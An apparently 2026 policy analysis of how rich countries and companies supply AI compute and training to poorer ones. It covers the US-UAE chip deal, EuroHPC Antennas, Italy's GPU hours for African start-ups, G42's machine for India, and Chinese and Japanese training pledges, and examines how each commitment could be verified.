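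A poor receiver is usually in the position of the side that gains 7. It values compute or training that it can't get elsewhere very highly, so it has good reason to keep its promises if it has the means. The holder is more likely to default, because a tier 0 country has little that a rich one badly wants. If the return were worth 4.5 to the holder instead of 6, the holder would need an 89% chance of another round to have reason to deliver, and at 4 or less it would never deliver. Strict conditions on the receiver don't make the holder any less likely to default, because the receiver already wants to comply.

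A poor country would do better to offer something the holder values more. Its universities might test the holder's models in languages that the holder's companies serve badly. It could also ask for support that costs the holder less. If the receiver took machine hours that would otherwise stand idle, and the holder's cost fell from 4 to 2, the holder's threshold would drop from 2/3 to 1/3. The example leaves out generosity, but some holders care about a receiver's progress for its own sake or for the diplomatic friendship it brings, and either motive adds to the 6.

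### The United States and the United Arab Emirates

The UAE is about as far from tier 0 as a receiver can be. When President Donald Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". It also promised to align its national security regulations further with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology to users whom Washington bars. These commitments supported an Emirati pledge from two months earlier to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

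In return, Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, The Star reported. Many would go to a new ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 gigawatts (GW) of electric power. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, noted that at full capacity the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand. Under the terms announced in the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus and American companies operate the data centres. Only American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers may use the compute, and the two governments work together to check who the customers are.

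Matching American and Emirati data centres by size gives the UAE's promise a quantity, which the looser Technology Prosperity Deals that Washington signed with other governments later in 2025 lacked. But the quantity is inexact. The White House compared the size and power of data centres, whereas The Star described investment that would match chip shipments dollar for dollar. A $4 billion aluminium smelter that an Emirati company plans in Oklahoma might count toward a dollar target but not toward a data-centre target. Because the UAE may "finance" data centres, it can also count ones that would exist without its money. For example, when MGX and its partners bought Aligned, the purchase by itself changed who owned the buildings but added no new ones.

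BIS issued the first licences in October 2025, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, but only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount in the United States. None of those chips were for G42, and further licences depended partly on how the Emirati plans developed. According to The Star, some Emirati officials were frustrated at the slow pace. Some American officials felt that Washington had got too little in return, especially on China, and that the May accord lacked detailed security conditions.

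US approval for G42 followed in November 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for the company, provided that it met security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the original plan implied for G42. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reported that on 8 May 2026, almost a year after the partnership began, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch had arrived.

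In the worked example, the UAE, as the receiver, went first, so the exchange depended on the United States wanting another round. The United States had good reason to want one, because most of the $1.4 trillion was still to come. The risks were also smaller than the headline figures suggest. The UAE had shown plans rather than finished data centres when it got its licences, and the licences did not themselves deliver any chips, so neither side stood to lose much if the other stopped.

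Hussain (2026), in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a policy paper for the New Lines Institute, suggested that the United States make the exchange more strictly conditional by tying each year's chip imports to Emirati regulatory cooperation and basing future shipments on current compliance. Washington instead relaxed the link between shipments and conditions. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a set of close partners that qualify for more exceptions from licensing. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lists the buyers that may now receive advanced chips without a licence: the UAE's government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, noted that the UAE is the only country in the group outside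 the multilateral export control regimes.

For these buyers, BIS gave up the chance to weigh each shipment against the investment made in return. The July rule sets conditions on approved users, compliance and ownership, but no amount that the UAE must spend on American data centres. The licence-free status of G42 and Core42 does, however, expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it. BIS did not define what becoming a US company involves. June Park, a political economist whom EnterpriseAM interviewed, thought Abu Dhabi was more likely to hold on to the status than to restructure the companies for it.

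Outsiders can check only part of what each side has delivered. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (June 2026) put the country "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets" without giving the targets. If the UAE spread its $1.4 trillion evenly over ten years, it would invest $140 billion a year. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council counted more than $100 billion since the 2025 visit, but that total covers announcements and includes trade as well as investment. Its list of deals includes $65.5 billion in aircraft orders from three Emirati airlines.

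The UAE and its partners have committed to build 5.7 GW of data-centre compute in the United States, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE ‘ahead of schedule’ to invest $1.4 trillion in US* (2026). That exceeds the 5 GW campus, so on paper the UAE has met the ratio. But this is a group commitment with no stated Emirati share or completion date. The individual American projects that EnterpriseAM describes are far smaller. Core42 is expanding a New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt) and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis.

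In Abu Dhabi, G42 was close to finishing the campus's first 200 MW in May 2026, the Business Council reported, and the embassy promised 500 MW by the end of the year. The plan for the rest is in doubt. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report from September that planners were replacing the single campus with smaller, better protected sites across the country. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect cost and timing. Since the UAE promised data centres in the United States at least as large as its own, it would owe less there if it built less at home, so the war could reduce what is built in both countries without either government breaking its word.

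An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million transaction, and Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether this also influenced the chip approvals. If it did, the published terms would be a poor guide to why the exchange has lasted or whether it would survive a change of president.

### Whether so rich a buyer is a receiver

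With $1.4 trillion to pledge, the UAE can look more like a landlord and large investor than a receiver. It pays for its chips and provides the land and power. According to Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, American cloud companies were to own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips there. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s money man pledges accelerated US investment* describes the campus as largely catering to US hyperscalers.

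But the UAE lacked permission to buy, and money alone could not get it. Since 2023 Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to the Gulf for fear that the chips would end up in China. Only the US government could lift that restriction, and it asked the Emirati government for something in exchange, which makes the UAE's case different from a commercial sale such as Cassava's deal with Nvidia.

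It seems fairest to divide the UAE's role by who uses the chips. The UAE is fully a receiver of the fifth planned for G42 and of any chips its government agencies import. For the rest it is a host, and gains income, nearby servers and a closer tie to Washington. It may also become a channel to poorer countries, because the American operators plan to sell cloud services within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, an area with nearly half the world's population. Customers in those countries would be buying from American companies, and their governments would have no part in the exchange between Washington and Abu Dhabi.

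Few countries could copy a bargain in which they give mostly capital in return, but Washington has considered making it a general rule. In March 2026 officials were debating a draft that would require investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees, for exports of 200,000 chips or more, according to The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its Gulf agreements, according to The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*.

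The draft's terms for the smallest orders would suit a poor receiver better. Even an installation of under 1,000 chips could need a licence, but the exporter could qualify for an exemption if it monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that kept them from joining a larger cluster. A country with no money to invest in Texas can still let somebody check where its chips are, which is worth something to Washington. But chips that cannot work together in large numbers are of limited use for training a big model, so the receiver would mostly have to adapt and run models that others had made.

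### Licences as leverage

A government or company that buys advanced American chips signs a contract with a seller, but delivery depends on BIS, which is not a party to that contract. BIS can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or rewrite the rules for a whole country. Park contrasts the UAE's standing status with the licence held by the Saudi company Humain, which won approval for the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025. Washington can revoke Humain's licence for a particular product or user, and Park warned that it "may be ephemeral". The UAE's status is also less permanent than it sounds, because BIS put the July rule into effect at once and without public consultation, as export control law allows, and could presumably withdraw it in the same way.

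Licensing therefore gives the holder an easy way to stop, which the theory of matching requires. The receiver can't stop as easily. The UAE can cancel future projects in the United States, but a data centre it has already paid for in New York stays there. A poor receiver that gives published test results in return can't take those back either.

American policy has also changed often enough to make long plans risky. The Biden administration slowed licences for the Gulf and then, in January 2025, published a global framework that capped chip sales to many countries, including the UAE. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it and formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the same rule that began requiring licences for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. Chips for American-headquartered companies in those five countries are exempt if the companies meet reporting requirements,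 so a local buyer may find it easier to rent from an American cloud provider than to own machines.

The November rule also affects data centres that already have their chips. According to The Vanguard USA, operators anywhere need a licence if they give companies from China, Russia, Iran or other listed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips can supply. Those that already do so have 90 days to obtain one or face restrictions on future exports. An operator could therefore lose its next shipment even if it followed every rule when it bought its chips. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that the aim is to stop China from reaching American technology through data centres overseas.

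A good argument for keeping supply revocable is that a holder that fears diversion and can't stop shipments later will probably refuse to ship at all. The power to revoke may therefore increase what receivers get. That argument is strongest when the holder uses the power only for security. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, welcomed parts of the March draft but worried that officials meant to use the controls "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". If one licence enforces both a security promise and an investment promise, the receiver can't tell which lapse would lead to it losing its chips. It may also fear losing them over an unrelated quarrel, in which case it should consider another round quite unlikely.

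China may soon have a comparable instrument. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that developers have made public in open-source releases or papers, and the ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

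How much a receiver can lose depends on the form of the support. It can keep using a model it has downloaded, whatever Beijing or Washington later decides, although it may not get the next version. It also keeps any chips in its own building but may be unable to replace them. If it relies on a cloud account, it has nothing left once the provider closes the account. A receiver with any bargaining power should therefore ask for the support that is hardest to withdraw early on, and schedule its own contribution for later. It could also ask for a year's notice of any cut that its own conduct did not cause. A holder could agree to that and still reserve the right to stop immediately if it found that chips had gone to a barred user.

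## Compute support: remote access, credits and machines on the receiver's soil

A machine in the receiver's own building is harder for a holder to take back than supercomputer time or cloud credits, but it requires much more from the receiver.

### How each form works

Suppose a university wants to adapt a speech recognition model to a local language using a holder's supercomputer. The university's engineers first apply for an allocation, which is a set number of hours on the machine. After approval, they upload the recordings, write instructions for the job and submit it to a queue shared with many other users. When the job has run, they download the adapted model. This process suits training, which can wait a few hours for a free slot, but it works poorly for a public service such as a phone line for farmers, whose callers need immediate answers.

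With cloud credits, a company such as Microsoft or Amazon Web Services (AWS) adds a sum to the university's account. The engineers choose a machine from a menu, start it within minutes and pay by the hour until the balance runs out. They can also host the finished model there for the public. Tsado and Lee, who favour putting machines in Africa, concede that credits are quick to start and look less risky to donors. But they report that African researchers often wait for newer GPUs until American users have finished for the day, and that strong teams use up their credits within months. Engineers who only rent machines also never learn to install and manage a cluster.

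A machine installed in the receiving country takes longer to provide than remote access or credits. The parties must agree on a site and an owner, obtain an export licence if the chips need one, and connect power and cooling. The receiver then needs operators, a budget for electricity and repairs, and a way to decide who may use the machine and for how long. Most of these costs are the same whether the machine is busy or idle.

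| The receiver supplies | Time on a holder's supercomputer | Cloud credits | Machine in the receiving country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Engineers who can prepare jobs for a shared machine | Engineers who can set up cloud services and watch the spending | The same engineers, plus operators and technicians |
| Data | Only data that may lawfully leave the country | The same, unless the cloud company has a local data centre | Any data, including records that must stay at home |
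| Power | Enough for an office | Enough for an office | A steady supply for chips and cooling, day and night |
| Connection | Good enough to move data in and results out | Continuous, if the public uses the service | Good local links; international ones matter less |

### The EuroHPC Antennas

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body through which the European Commission and 38 participating states buy and run supercomputers. Its AI Factories are centres that give companies and researchers access to a supercomputer suited to AI, along with data, training and technical help. An AI Factory Antenna is a national access point to one of these centres, for countries that don't want to buy their own supercomputer.

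*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Antennas Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2025) sets out the terms for bids, which EuroHPC invited in April 2025. Each Antenna had to be linked to an AI Factory that EuroHPC had already selected and give its country's users remote access to that factory's machine. It could add a small system of its own for adapting and testing models. The Antenna and the factory were expected to sign a memorandum of understanding on how they would work together. The EU would pay up to half of each Antenna's eligible costs, to a maximum of €5 million, from a total budget of up to €70 million.

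EuroHPC chose 13 Antennas in October 2025. The EU's share is about €55 million, an average of just over €4 million each, and participating states are to match it, according to AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025). Seven of the Antennas are in EU member states. The other six are in Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which the European Commission's *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* (2025) calls partner countries.

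This is pairing in a fairly strict sense, because each Antenna has a named factory abroad and both sides fund the same project. But the factory may not have a machine yet. The table shows the 13 links and the state of each factory's hardware in January 2026, as listed in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*.

| Antenna | Linked AI Factory | Hardware in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Finland (LUMI) and Germany (JUPITER) | LUMI running; JUPITER close to production |
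| Cyprus | Greece (Pharos) | Under installation |
| Hungary | Germany (JUPITER) | Close to production |
| Ireland | France and Luxembourg | Luxembourg's running; France's in procurement |
| Latvia | Finland (LUMI) | Running |
| Malta | Greece (Pharos) | Under installation |
| Slovakia | Austria | In preparation |
| Iceland | Finland (LUMI) | Running |
| Moldova | Poland (PIAST) | In preparation |
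| North Macedonia | Greece (Pharos) | Under installation |
| Serbia | Greece (Pharos) and Italy | Italy's running; Greece's under installation |
| Switzerland | Finland (LUMI), with Spain, Sweden and Italy | Running, except Sweden's |
| United Kingdom | Germany (HammerHAI) | In procurement |

Six of the 13 Antennas therefore had a partner with a working machine at the start of 2026, and Hungary's Antenna was about to get one. In most of these cases the factory was lending time on an older supercomputer while it bought a new one for AI. The other six Antennas had partners whose machines were still planned, on order or awaiting installation.

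Neither the call nor the selection announcement specifies how much compute any Antenna will get. The memoranda could do so, and EuroHPC expected all 13 by mid-2026, but it appears to have published neither their terms nor the number of hours Antenna users ran during the year. An outsider can check whether the EU paid its €55 million, but not how many GPU hours a start-up in Skopje should expect from Greece.

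EuroHPC could easily produce such a number because it already counts the time it awards, which came to 145 million node hours for 2,334 projects between December 2021 and January 2026. (A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, and EuroHPC's GPU nodes hold about four GPUs each.) A good reason to leave out a quota is that EuroHPC awards time through calls open to scientists and companies across Europe, so reserving hours for a small country that couldn't use them would take them from others who could. A modest guaranteed minimum, with unused hours returning to the common pool every few months, would assure small countries some access and let others use the hours they don't.

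Moldova fits the label of rich partner least well and perhaps has the most to gain. Its Antenna, FAIMA, will cost €10 million, half of it paid by the EU, according to Logos Press' *Moldova to Build €10 Million Artificial Intelligence Antenna*. Moldova had confirmed its own €5 million by early 2026, partly by counting existing facilities at the Technical University, which will house the first servers. FAIMA is meant to serve agriculture, medicine, digital government and the creative industries. Michelle Iliev, a state secretary at the economy ministry, said Moldova would use the large factories' resources instead of its own electricity.

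The grant agreement was still unsigned in February 2026. Marina Bzovy, who runs the Moldova IT Park, a tax zone for technology companies, expected it to be signed in April and said it would not be clear until then how the cooperation would work. She also hoped that Moldovan companies would gain access to the whole network. They may need it, because Moldova's assigned partner in Poznań had no machine yet. If the Polish project runs late, Moldova will have paid for staff and local servers without yet receiving the main thing it was promised. No published document specifies what Poland would owe in that case.

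Switzerland and the United Kingdom are unusual receivers because both run large computing centres. The Swiss Antenna plans to open its Alps supercomputing infrastructure to users elsewhere in Europe, which would give other countries compute in return. Moldova and North Macedonia have no comparable machine to offer and contribute mainly money, local knowledge and users.

### The AI Hub and its 1.5 million hours

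Unlike the Antennas, Italy's programme for African start-ups has a stated amount of compute. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development opened in Rome in June 2025 under the Mattei Plan, Italy's framework for cooperation with Africa. Italy's industry ministry and UNDP lead it jointly, with the G7's endorsement. In February 2026 the hub and Cineca, the Italian consortium that runs the Leonardo supercomputer, announced 1.5 million GPU hours for 130 African innovators, according to the Embassy of Italy in Kenya's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). Microsoft and AWS added cloud credits.

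Italy's offer of 1.5 million GPU hours equals about 171 chips running nonstop for a year. Shared equally, it gives each venture about 11,500 hours, or one chip for a year and four months. The 30,324 GPUs in EuroHPC's working supercomputers, including Leonardo's, could supply about 266 million hours a year. Italy's offer is a little over half of one per cent of that.

For a start-up, 11,500 hours is a lot. Tsado and Lee estimated that most of the data scientists who rented GPUs in the Zindi sample could afford about two hours a day on an older Nvidia A100 chip. At that rate, the hours would last almost 16 years. They should be enough to adapt an existing model several times, but nowhere near enough to train a leading one.

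Shikoh Gitau estimates that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year. The Digital Watch transcript shows that Gitau meant a constant rate, totalling 7.5 million hours over three years, although the summary above it reads as though demand would triple. Italy's offer of 1.5 million hours would therefore cover 60% of one year's need or 20% of three years'. Gitau told the session that 1.1 million hours remained to be found after Italy's offer, but these figures leave a one-year gap of 1 million, or less if the hours Africa already has count towards the total.

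The estimate of 2.5 million GPU-hours a year looks low. It equals about 285 chips running continuously, for a continent of well over a billion people. Cassava's planned 2,000 GPUs, which Gitau mentioned in the same talk, could supply about 17.5 million hours a year at full use, seven times the estimate. Gitau also suggested that Burundi alone might want 50 megawatts of computing. At roughly one kilowatt per chip with cooling, that would run some 50,000 GPUs and supply well over 100 times the estimate for all of Africa. The estimate is best read as what researchers and model builders need "to start computing well", in Gitau's words, not as a ceiling on demand.

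Gitau's estimate of existing supply, 125,000 hours a year or 5% of the need, has a similar problem, because it is the output of only 14 chips. The 4% of Zindi's 11,000 data scientists who rent GPUs would alone use about 320,000 hours a year at two hours a day each. Gitau's 5% compares hours supplied with hours needed, while the other 5% cited in discussions of African compute is Tsado and Lee's figure for the share of data scientists with any GPU access.

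It is harder to establish whether the 1.5 million hours have arrived, because the hub's partners describe them in different words. The February release announced the hours, and in it Italy's ambassador to Kenya, Vincenzo Del Monaco, already called them "distributed". The Italian embassy's page on the hub now lists "1.5M GPU Hours Deployed" among its achievements. An announced hour is an offer, an allocated hour is one that a particular venture may use, and a used hour is one in which a chip did that venture's work. "Distributed" most naturally means allocated, and "deployed" could mean either allocated or used.

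*Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (UNDP, June 2026) gives firmer evidence that the programme ran, reporting that the 130 start-ups had accessed GPUs on Leonardo. Crane AI Labs processed Luganda, a Ugandan language, there and was the first African language technology company to run a model on a European supercomputer of this kind. But UNDP gives no total for hours used, and it counts a venture that logged in once as having had access, just like one that ran for 11,500 hours. Cineca must have the usage logs, as any centre that shares out a supercomputer does, and publishing the total would show how much computing the start-ups did.

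The exchange is also loosely matched, because the start-ups owe Italy nothing specific and no African government has to give anything in return for the compute hours. Italy may gain business partners instead. In June 2026 the hub arranged seven partnerships in Bologna, including one in which an Italian agricultural institute will validate crop disease models from the start-up DeepLeaf. At the New Delhi session, the moderator credited Gitau with the idea of a stricter exchange, in which technology companies that want African data would have to provide compute infrastructure for it. The receiving country could then withhold the data if the companies did not provide the infrastructure.

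The hub works with 18 partner countries in Africa. Nigeria, which ranks first on Gitau's index of demand, is not one of them, although UNDP describes the start-ups as coming from across the continent.

### A supercomputer for India

G42, the Abu Dhabi company that receives American chips under the exchange between Washington and the UAE, has agreed to supply India with a machine called Condor Galaxy India. It will consist of 64 CS-3 systems from the California chipmaker Cerebras, according to G42 (2026). G42 will install, operate and maintain it with the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), an Indian government institute. The UAE is thus a receiver in one pairing and a holder in another, although it mainly holds money, engineering experience and a close relationship with an American supplier.

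Its stated capacity is 8 exaflops, or 8 quintillion calculations a second. This figure isn't comparable with the total for EuroHPC's eight working systems, which is about 0.9 exaflops. The Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen's *Indien får amerikansk AI-superdator av Abu Dhabi* points out that the 8 exaflops count calculations on 16-bit numbers, which are good enough for most AI work. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, which take far more computing power to process.

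India and the UAE have announced this machine repeatedly. A memorandum on digital infrastructure that they signed in 2024 already included it, along with a 2-gigawatt data centre and joint work on AI models, according to siliconindia's *Microsoft-Backed G42 to Build India's Largest Supercomputer with 8 Exaflop Power*. Manu Jain, who heads G42's Indian business, gave no timeline then. By 19 January 2026 the governments had "agreed in principle" to set up the cluster, according to the Indian prime minister's office (PMIndia, *List of Outcomes*). A month later the same office welcomed the completion of a term sheet, a summary of the main terms that parties usually write before a full contract, and said that this began the machine's implementation (PMIndia, *Visit of the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi*, 2026).

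On 15 May 2026 the two sides exchanged documents again, in front of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the UAE's president. G42 announced that they had formalised the framework and commercial terms, but on the Indian side, narendramodi.in's *List of Outcomes* (2026) still describes the document as a term sheet to "pave the way for collaboration". Neither list of outcomes includes the 2-gigawatt data centre from 2024.

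The agreement settles who will supply the machine, how large it will be and who will run it, and it gives India control over data. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *G42, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Cerebras partner* (2026), the machine is to sit in India under rules that India sets, with all data staying in the country, and universities, start-ups, small companies and ministries will be able to use it. None of the announcements gives an opening date, a price or a rule for dividing time among these users. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 to build supercomputer for India* (2026) also noted the missing timeline. Two years after the first memorandum, outsiders therefore had no way to tell whether the machine was late.

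India would be building on existing capacity. Its government had brought more than 45,000 GPUs into a common facility by June 2026, and 237 projects had used subsidised compute by August, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). India also has engineers, users and an institute that has run supercomputers for decades. A country with none of these would get much less from the same 64 systems.

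### Does remote access create dependence?

The usual complaint about remote access is that the receiver never owns anything. UNDP warned in *Africa's AI Moment* that if Africa doesn't own the foundations of AI, it will "continually pay rent to those who do". The warning is awkward for UNDP, which helps to run the Leonardo programme, but the concern is serious because the owner of the machine decides the price, the receiver's place in the queue and when access ends. Saurabh Garg said that most of the countries his New Delhi working group consulted wanted agency in AI as well as access to it.

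The reply is that a small country can't afford an idle machine. Gitau, who earlier worked on digital projects for the African Development Bank, recalled buying computers for countries and returning three years later to find that nobody had switched them on. The same could easily happen with GPUs, which lose their value quickly.

The cost argument comes down to one comparison. Let *c* be the cost of owning a machine for each GPU hour it could supply, *r* the price of renting a GPU hour elsewhere, and *u* the share of its hours that people actually use. Each useful hour on the owned machine costs *c*/*u*, so owning is cheaper only if

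*u* > *c*/*r*.

A hypothetical cluster of 64 GPUs that costs $3.4 million over four years, including power and staff, could supply 2.24 million GPU-hours, so *c* is about $1.50. If renting costs $3 an hour, buying is cheaper only if the cluster is in use more than half the time. At 10% use, each hour used costs $15. If a holder gives its hours away, as Italy does, no local machine can compete on cost while the free access lasts.

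Tsado and Lee reached the opposite result for Africa. They estimate that $1 million in credits would give ten start-ups five hours a day each on an A100 for two years, or about 36,500 hours in total. The same money spent on local machines would give 15 start-ups ten hours a day each for five years, or about 274,000 hours. But their rental price works out at about $33 an hour, twice the rate implied by their remark about what $1,000 a month buys. The price may be high because cloud companies often rent A100s in servers of eight. If a start-up could rent a single chip for $4 an hour, $1 million would buy 250,000 hours, almost as many as local machines would provide. The estimate for local machines also assumes that 15 start-ups will keep them busy for five years.

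Where demand is strong, that assumption can be safe. IIT Madras, an Indian technical university, opened its PARAM Shakti supercomputer in May 2025 and by January 2026 was using more than 80% of its capacity. At that level idle machines are a minor concern, and India has a good case for a machine at home. The case is much weaker in a tier 0 country with a handful of trained engineers, frequent blackouts and no agreed project for the machine. Whether a domestic machine makes economic sense therefore depends on how much local work is ready to run, which doesn't always follow from a country's size or income. A small country could reach enough demand by pooling its work with its neighbours', as South Africa's shared centre already does for its region to some extent.

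Besides cost, law and distance can limit remote access. If the law forbids a health ministry to send patient records abroad, the ministry can't process them on cheap computing time in Bologna. Shaun Seow, who heads the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, told the New Delhi session that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make it impractical for countries as far apart as India and Indonesia to share compute. Such delays are an obstacle to splitting one job between distant machines and to services that must respond instantly, but they hardly affect a university that sends off a training job in the evening and collects the result the next day.

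The objection is strongest for systems that must run all the time, because whoever controls the foreign machine can stop them. It is weaker for training, since the receiver keeps the finished model. Crane AI Labs did its work on Leonardo, and its plans include voice tools that run offline on phones. If Italy closed the account, those tools would still work, but the company would need another machine to improve its model. G42 and its university partner likewise trained a Hindi and English model, Nanda, on an existing Condor Galaxy cluster before India had one of its own.

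Ownership doesn't end dependence either. India's new machine will sit on Indian soil under Indian rules, but its chips are American and G42 will help to run it, so India will rely on US suppliers and G42 for spare parts, software and eventual replacements. Mint's *Inside India's quest to build a sovereign AI chip* (2026) recounts that the United States blocked the sale of a supercomputer to India in October 1985, and that India responded by founding C-DAC in 1988 to build one, which it did by 1991. C-DAC is now also designing an AI chip, with a target budget of $200 million over five years, partly as a fallback in case of sanctions. Hardly any of the countries in the lower tiers could attempt to design their own.

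Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a technology philanthropy, doubted at the same session that owning chips in a particular place does much for the people who live there. He is right that the benefit isn't automatic, but he overlooks what a country learns by running its own equipment. Engineers who have repaired a cluster can judge the next supplier's offer better than those who have only rented. Iceland's Antenna is an inexpensive way to combine remote and local computing. Its users will run large jobs on LUMI in Finland and keep a small system at home for testing and training. For a country in one of the lower tiers, a few dozen local GPUs and a guaranteed allocation abroad would probably be a better first request than a national supercomputer, if the agreement states the number of hours and how much notice the holder must give before ending them.

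## Training support: people trained and capacity gained

Someone has to prepare the jobs that run on a foreign supercomputer and repair the small cluster at home, and several governments have promised to train the people who will. They usually announce training support as a number of people, which looks as easy to check as a number of GPU hours. But "1,000 people trained" can refer to any of four quantities:

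- places that the holder offered
- people who attended
- people who can do the work afterwards, such as adapting a speech model or writing rules for buying AI systems
- people who are still doing that work in the receiving country a year later

The numbers normally shrink from the top of the list to the bottom, and they also get harder to count. A holder already knows how many places it offered. Counting the people who attended requires a register. Measuring how many can do the work requires a test, preferably with another one before the course, since some people arrive already able to do it. Counting those still at work requires finding the graduates a year later and getting them to answer.

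The holder's control shrinks in the same way. It can open 1,000 training places by itself, but whether graduates have jobs to return to depends largely on the receiver. It is therefore fair for a holder to promise only places, as long as nobody reports them as capacity gained.

### China's workshops and 5,000 places

China's programme grew out of a resolution on AI capacity-building that it promoted and the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. China followed with an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu* describes the plan as "five visions and ten major actions". China and Zambia also started a group of supportive countries, many of which had backed the resolution.

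By October 2025 China had held three workshops on AI capacity building, a pace that Ahmed Saleh of Egypt's foreign ministry called "remarkably fast" in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, officials from more than 20 countries attended the October workshop. A longer, two-week course in Shanghai in April 2026 had 21 participants from 12 developing countries, according to CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University. In September 2026 representatives of 37 countries spent six days at Peking University, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value*.

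In July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced that China will provide developing countries with 5,000 "opportunities" for AI training and seminars over five years, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). That is 1,000 a year, or about 38 for each of some 130 developing countries over the five years. An opportunity is a place offered, so an official who attends two workshops uses two. Places offered are the easiest of the four quantities to deliver.

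The length of each training opportunity matters even more than the number offered. If every opportunity were a six-day workshop, the pledge would provide about 82 person-years of training. If each were a two-week course like the one in Shanghai, it would provide about 192, and if each were a one-year degree, it would provide 5,000. Any of the three would fulfil the pledge as Xi worded it.

Xinhua mentions no obligation on the countries that take up the places in its short account. Assistant foreign minister Liu Bin told the September workshop that the key to capacity-building is "not unilateral provision" but helping developing countries gain the ability to develop on their own. A matched commitment would make that aim specific, for example through a ministry's promise to give its returning official a defined job. Officials at the same workshop wanted talent, infrastructure, AI models and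 governance expertise, according to China Daily's *Harnessing AI to narrow world tech gap* (2026). A week of discussions and site visits can help with governance expertise and perhaps lead to the others later.

China released a progress report on the Action Plan in October 2026, according to People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Regular reporting by the country that has the capacity is better than none, but it is easier to count workshops than to find out what Saleh and his fellow participants have been able to do in their ministries since.

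### Japan's 30,000 and 500

Japan made a larger training commitment in August 2025, when Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba announced at a conference with African leaders that it would train 30,000 "AI industry personnel" in Africa over three years. The plan, set out in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Human Resource Development in Africa*, centres on hub universities, which will also host innovation challenges. Japan will work with African universities that its development agency, JICA, already has ties with, and with the University of Tokyo and the Matsuo Institute. iAfrica reported that the University of Tokyo's Matsuo Lab signed a partnership with UNDP to provide the training.

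"AI industry personnel" is a generous label, because the main course is an introduction to AI through data science. It covers machine learning, handling large data sets, visualisation and business problems such as marketing. A graduate might be able to forecast a retailer's sales but probably couldn't run a GPU cluster. Japan has a separate target of 500 "core" AI professionals, one for every 60 people in the headline figure, and they are the most likely to change what a university or a ministry can do.

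Japan has a good record of reaching headcounts. It had earlier promised to train 300,000 people in three years in fields from agriculture to justice, and by April 2025 it had trained more than that, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That makes the 30,000 target fairly believable. But the promise could be shallow, because a government that trained ten times as many people in the previous period could get part of the way by adding AI modules to courses it would have run anyway. A baseline count of the Africans Japan was already training in AI and data science before August 2025 would show how much of the training is new.

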